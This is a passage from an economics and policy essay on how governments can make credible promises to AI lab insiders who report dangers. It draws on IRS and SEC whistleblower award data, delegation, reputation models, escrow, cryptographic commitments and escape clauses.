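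| Device | Promise it can bind | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Award fixed by statute | Payment | Long delays, budget cuts, a decision not to bring a case |
| Delegation to a body with other aims | Action, sometimes investigation | The government taking the decision back |
| Reputation | Any promise whose breach insiders can see | A breach when the stakes are unusually high |
| Ombudsman or escrow agent | Secrecy, payment | Court orders, official inaction |
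| Cryptography | Secrecy, the random choice of whom to investigate | A careless investigation, a political decision |

### Awards that a court can enforce

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tried both discretionary and mandatory awards for informants. An 1867 law let the Treasury pay informants whatever it considered necessary, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS adds its support to informant protections on National Whistleblower Day*. Nothing obliged it to pay. In *Merrick v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a published offer was not a contract, and that the government owed an informant a reward only once the two sides had agreed on a specific sum.

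A 2006 law added mandatory awards for larger cases. According to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), an informant whose information substantially contributes to a case generally receives 15–30% of what the IRS collects if more than $2 million is in dispute. Informants can appeal the award decision to the US Tax Court. Awards in smaller cases are still discretionary.

In fiscal year 2024 the IRS made 21 mandatory awards worth $120.5 million, or 26.3% of the money collected in those cases. It also made 84 discretionary awards worth $3.0 million, or 17.4% of the money collected in those cases. The gap is consistent with a legal right making the agency more generous, but the larger cases may also have come with better information. The discretionary awards show that an agency sometimes pays a sizable share when it doesn't have to.

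Whistleblowers with a right to payment can still wait years for the money. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, put the average wait for a mandatory award at 11.26 years, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS Whistleblower Office awards more than doubled in FY23*. The IRS reports that the average fell by 3.7% the following year. Much of the delay comes from the law, because the IRS cannot pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. Once a case met all the requirements, the IRS took an average of 48 days to pay.

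At an interest rate of 5%, $1 million paid in 11.26 years is worth about $577,000 today. In the running example, a regulator that paid this late would have to promise about 12, rather than 7, to get the insider to tell the whole truth.

Congress has also reduced the awards it promised. A 2011 budget law imposes automatic cuts on many government payments, and in fiscal year 2024 it took 5.7% off every IRS award, totaling more than $7 million. An award at the 15% minimum therefore came to 14.1%. A reform bill would exempt awards from these cuts, add interest to late payments, and let whistleblowers stay anonymous in court by default. At present, an informant who goes to court to enforce payment may put their promised secrecy at risk.

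The right to appeal does not extend to the investigation. In *Li v. Commissioner* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the Tax Court cannot review the IRS's decision to reject a tip without acting on it.

### How much discretion the SEC keeps

Under the U.S. Code, the SEC "shall pay" an informant between 10% and 30% of what it collects if the informant's original information led to a successful case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), awards come from a fund financed entirely by sanctions on lawbreakers. The SEC therefore can't hire more staff by refusing an award, so it has less reason to refuse than the regulator in the running example, which kept whatever it did not pay.

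The SEC has also limited its own discretion over the amount. Since December 2020, it has presumed that an informant should get the full 30% if that is $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply if the informant took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting. At first the SEC kept the power to reduce awards above $5 million because of their size, as National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Whistleblower Program Rules* explains. Under the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2022), it may now consider an award's size only as a reason to increase it.

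The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, introduced a similar presumption in October 2026. It expects the presumption to cover about 82% of its awards, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). An informant with a clean record and a modest case can now reasonably expect 30% from either agency, rather than the 10% the statute guarantees. But the agencies wrote these presumptions and can repeal them, and the SEC has already changed its policy on large awards within two years.

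A bigger uncertainty is whether an informant will qualify for an award at all. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. Informants can appeal a denial, but the US Court of Appeals overturns one only if it is arbitrary, unlawful or unsupported by substantial evidence. The statute allows no appeal over an amount within the 10–30% range. The process can also take years. The *Pederson Appendix*, a US Supreme Court filing, concerns a stock fraud from which the SEC recovered over $11 million. The SEC invited award claims in March 2019, and one was still in litigation in January 2026.

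The SEC's total awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to about $60 million in 2025, then rose to about $158 million in 2026, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The statutory range stayed the same throughout. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency denied all 24 claims that quarter. By the end of the fiscal year, however, 65 people had received awards. A few very large awards can move these totals, so the swings don't prove that the SEC broke its word. The fall in the SEC's enforcement actions from 784 to 348 over the same period is a more lasting worry for informants, because a guaranteed percentage pays nothing if the agency never brings the case.

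Legal entitlements work best when a judge can easily check what the agency owes. A court can calculate 15% of a sum collected, but it would struggle to decide whether a researcher's forecast of disaster deserved a reward. A legislature could avoid this problem by funding fixed payments for warnings and basing eligibility only on formal conditions, such as a lab employee's signature under penalty of perjury. It could also help enforce the promise of secrecy by letting informants sue an agency that leaks their names. US tax law already lets taxpayers sue the government when an official unlawfully discloses their returns.

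### Letting a more reluctant agency decide

A court can enforce a payment much more easily than it can stop a government from acting on a known danger. Monetary policy suggests another way to bind the government's actions. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan a government can announce is often one it will later want to abandon, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to build. It can announce that it won't protect houses there, but people build anyway because they expect it will want to build dams once the houses exist.

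Central banks have the same problem. A bank may promise low inflation, but once employers and workers have agreed on wages, it can raise employment by letting inflation rise. Employers and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker would choose lower inflation without having to promise it.

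The same solution works in the running example. Suppose the legislature gives the decision to an agency that cares more than the public does about the disruption a halt causes, and so adds 3 to the loss from any halt. If an insider reports danger, the agency counts a loss of 7 from halting the model and 6 from restricting it, so it restricts. The insider therefore tells the truth, and the public's expected loss is 1.8, the same as under a binding promise to restrict.

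Any extra weight above 2 would be enough, but a larger one gives more protection against a shift in public mood. If a public scare made the loss from restricting a dangerous model 7 instead of 6, an agency that added 3 to the loss from a halt would become indifferent between halting and restricting, while one that added 4 would still restrict.

Rogoff also warned that a central banker who cares only about inflation does too little to help when the economy suffers an unexpected shock. Similarly, a good regulator of AI should be reluctant to halt models but still able to. Suppose one model would cause a loss of 200 if it were only restricted and 4 if it were halted. An agency that adds 4 to the loss from a halt compares 8 with 200 and halts the model. If the law had abolished the power to halt, the public would lose 200.

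The economist Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1995 that delegation moves the commitment problem without removing it, because a government that can appoint an independent agency can also overrule it. After a frightening report, ministers might replace the agency's head or halt the model themselves. Fixed terms of office make this harder. If the reluctant agency has to share the report with a department that can halt models, the insider will base their decision on what that department would do.

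The legislature also risks appointing people who are simply friendly to the industry. Suppose the agency also exaggerates the cost of restrictions by 3. It will then leave every model alone if it hears nothing from insiders, and the public's expected loss will be 6.0 instead of 3.2. The legislature needs officials who dislike halts but will readily impose restrictions, and it may not be able to tell them apart from officials who dislike all regulation.

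Delegation can also make the promise to investigate binding. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee showed in *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) that a government that cannot commit to auditing taxpayers can delegate the audits to an official and base the official's pay on totals such as audit spending. In the earlier example with 200 certificates, the legislature could fund 56 investigations a year and bar inspectors from spending the money on anything else. Inspectors would then save nothing by skipping certificates they believed to be true. They might still do the work badly, since they would expect to find nothing.

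### When is a reputation worth keeping?

A regulator that deals with insiders repeatedly may keep its promises without any legal duty, because it would lose future reports if it broke them. In the running example, suppose the regulator has promised to restrict, but not halt, models that insiders report as dangerous. It gains 6 − 4 = 2 by halting one of these models. If insiders then stop telling the truth, its expected loss on every later case rises by 1.4, from 1.8 to 3.2.

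Let δ be the regulator's *discount factor*, the weight it gives to the next case relative to the present one. The future cost of breaking the promise is 1.4 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1.4δ/(1 − δ). The regulator keeps its word if this is at least 2, which means

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 1.4) ≈ 0.59.

This is not very demanding, and insiders don't have to distrust the regulator forever. If δ is 0.9, the threat of distrust in the next two cases is enough, because the regulator would lose 1.4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 2.39.

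A possible change of government makes future cases matter less to today's officials. Suppose there is a 20% chance before each new case that a new government takes over and ignores the promise. If that happens, today's officials gain nothing further from having kept it, so the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is still above the 0.59 needed to make the promise credible. If the chance of a new government is above about 35%, the effective factor falls below 0.59 and the promise is no longer credible, even before the government changes.

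How often cases arise matters just as much. Suppose the regulator discounts the future by 5% a year. With no political risk, it keeps its promise as long as a new case comes up at least every ten years or so. If there is also a 10% chance each year of a government that ignores the promise, cases must come up at least every 3.4 years. With a 25% chance, they must come up at least every 19 months or so. The SEC brings hundreds of enforcement actions a year, so it easily meets this standard. An AI agency that supervises a handful of labs and receives one serious report every few years might not.

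A reputation for paying is harder to sustain in this example. The scheme that paid 2 for a report of danger had a total loss of 2.7, and losing the scheme raises the regulator's loss by only 0.5 per case. Refusing one payment saves 2. The regulator therefore needs a discount factor of at least 2/2.5 = 0.8 to keep paying, which is a good reason to leave payment to the courts.

All this assumes that insiders notice a broken promise. They can see that a model has been halted, though not always whether a report led to the halt. They are much less likely to hear that an agency refused an award or ignored a tip. Published figures help, but they can be misleading. The SEC rewarded about one person for every 530 tips it received in fiscal year 2024, but two people sent over 14,000 of those tips, according to its annual report. Excluding them, the rate was about one for every 230. A new AI agency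 would have no record. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programmes have started slowly, perhaps because few people knew about them, and suggest mandatory training and public endorsements to build trust.

Reputation is weakest in the cases that matter most for AI. Suppose one model is so dangerous that halting it, rather than restricting it, would save the regulator 20 instead of the usual 2. If future cases are of ordinary size, the regulator keeps its promise only if its discount factor is at least 20/21.4, or 0.93. If the model could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would break the promise at any plausible discount factor, and most people would want it to. A reputation for restraint can therefore reassure someone who has a moderate problem to report, but probably not someone who has a catastrophic risk to report.

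### Ombudsmen and escrow agents

A regulator can also make some promises more believable by giving up control of the things it might misuse. An ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints, could receive reports from lab employees, check that they work where they say they do, and pass on the substance without the names, so that the regulator has no names to leak. The ombudsman could also publish how many reports the regulator followed up, so that insiders could judge the regulator by its record. But an ombudsman normally has no power to make the regulator investigate or to limit its response.

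Courts may also be able to break an intermediary's promise of secrecy. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the interviewees died. British police investigating a 1972 murder then asked for the recordings, and US courts made the college hand over some of them in 2013. An ombudsman for AI insiders would need a legal privilege against such demands, or would have to delete names as soon as possible. Deleting names would make it harder for informants to claim an award or prove that a later dismissal was retaliation.

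The regulator can protect the payment by depositing it with an escrow agent, such as a bank or a court, before anyone reports. The agent releases the money when an agreed event occurs, so the regulator can no longer save money by changing its mind. However, the agent must be able to check that the event happened. A bank can confirm that the regulator received a report or that a court imposed a fine, but not that a report was decisive. Smart contracts, which are programs that release money automatically, have the same limitation. Escrows can also hold a report until a colleague files a matching one, but that serves a different purpose.

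### What cryptography can and cannot enforce

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that insiders would otherwise have to place in an intermediary. One useful tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a note sealed in an envelope and left on a table. The writer cannot change the note, and nobody else can read it until the writer opens the envelope.

A regulator could use one to prove that it really selects labs for investigation at random, which insiders otherwise have to take on trust:

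1. Before labs submit their certificates of safety, the regulator chooses a long random number and publishes a *hash* of it. This is a short code that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can feasibly work backwards.
2. After the certificates arrive, a public lottery produces another number.
3. A published formula combines the two numbers and picks 40% of the certificates.
4. When the investigations are over, the regulator reveals its number. Anyone can check that it matches the hash and that the regulator investigated the labs the formula picked.

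The labs can't predict the selection, and the regulator can't steer it towards or away from a particular lab because the lottery comes after the hash. If the regulator skips a lab or refuses to reveal its number, everyone can see that it broke the rules. But no code can verify that the inspectors searched thoroughly.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An insider could use one to show that they are on a lab's employee list without revealing which employee they are. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described a related tool, the ring signature, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). One member of a group signs a message, and readers can confirm that someone in the group signed it but can't tell who.

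Even good cryptography does little to protect the writer's anonymity if the message describes a test that only a few people knew about. A signature also proves only that an employee wrote the message, not that the warning is true.

The noisy channel protects insiders by sometimes altering their reports before the regulator sees them. Several independent organisations might be able to run this channel using cryptography. Each could hold part of an encrypted report, so that none could read it alone, and together they could alter it with the stated probability. They could then prove that they had followed the rule.

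This design would have to prevent insiders from proving what they originally reported. Otherwise, insiders whose reports of safety came out as "danger" would prove it to avoid the restrictions, and the regulator would know which alarms were false. Designers of electronic voting systems face a similar problem, because a voter who can prove how they voted can sell their vote.

None of these tools can enforce a regulator's promise about what action it will take. Software can withhold a name or release a payment, but it cannot stop a minister who has learned that a model is dangerous from ordering the lab to switch it off.

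### When should a promise give way?

The best argument against binding the regulator is that it should be free to halt the model if it learns of an imminent disaster, whatever it has promised.

A small change to the running example shows how much rigidity can cost. Of 100 models, 70 are safe, 29 are dangerous in the usual way, and one would cause a catastrophe unless the regulator halted it. Failing to halt that model costs the regulator 200, while halting it costs 4. The insider who knows about it gets −50 if the catastrophe happens and −12 from a halt, so this insider wants a halt. The table compares the regulator's average losses:

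| What the regulator has promised | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It halts the catastrophic model and restricts the other 99 | 3.18 |
| Never to do more than restrict | It restricts all 30 dangerous models | 3.74 |
| To restrict, except in a catastrophe | It halts one model and restricts 29 | 1.78 |

In this example, the rigid promise is worse than no promise whenever the loss from an unprevented catastrophe exceeds 144. The promise leads insiders to report ordinary dangers, but it also stops the regulator from acting on a warning of catastrophe. An insider who knows of a catastrophe would give that warning even without a promise, because nobody else would ask for a halt and the regulator can therefore believe the request.

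An *escape clause*, which releases the regulator from its promise in stated circumstances, gives the best result in the table, but it is hard to decide who should judge whether those circumstances exist. If the regulator judges, the promise is worthless, because the regulator prefers to halt any model it knows to be dangerous and so will call every reported danger a catastrophe.

A court could decide instead, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. As with the 0.3 lottery, insiders will report ordinary dangers as long as the court wrongly allows a halt in no more than 30% of cases. If it does so in 40% of cases, insiders will hide ordinary dangers, and a regulator bound to leave alone any model that insiders call safe would have an average loss of 5.84. Insiders have to estimate the error rate before the court has heard any cases, so the clause should start narrow.

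*Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) studies escape clauses in ordinary regulation. It shows that a regulator that cannot write a separate contract in advance for every cost level a firm might have can gain by leaving the high-cost cases open and making a new offer when a firm reports one. Sweden's Electricity Act works roughly like this. A network company can ask the regulator to raise its revenue cap if circumstances warrant it. When a company does so, the law requires a new cap but doesn't set its level.

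The clause weakens the promise in their model as well. Firms with high costs sometimes claim to have lower ones because they fear what the regulator will do once it knows the truth. The regulator also offers at most two new contracts, however many cost levels the clause covers, so the clause adds less flexibility than it seems to. Widening it lets the regulator adapt the terms to more firms, but worsens the distortion from negotiating without commitment.

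In Tangerås and Gick's model, the firm invokes the clause, not the regulator. The law could similarly let AI insiders waive the regulator's promise of restraint, since that promise exists to reassure them. An employee who reported a danger would state whether the regulator may halt the model. In the example with 100 models, the insider who knows of the catastrophe would agree to a halt, and the 29 who know of ordinary dangers would refuse. The average loss would be 1.78, and no court would have to classify the danger.

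The informant should have to decide whether to sign the waiver when filing the report, since officials could otherwise pressure a frightened employee to sign one later. The approach also relies on the insider's judgement and motives. An employee will refuse the waiver if they underestimate a catastrophe, or if they would lose so much equity in a halt that even a catastrophe seems preferable.

The promise must also let the regulator act on what it learns elsewhere. If its own tests show that a catastrophe is near, it should not be barred from halting a model because an employee once reported it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who force a witness to testify under immunity can still charge that witness if they prove that their evidence came from an independent source. An AI law could likewise allow a halt based on evidence the regulator obtained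 without the insider's help. But officials who have read a report know which test to run, so a judge would have to decide whether they would have run it anyway.
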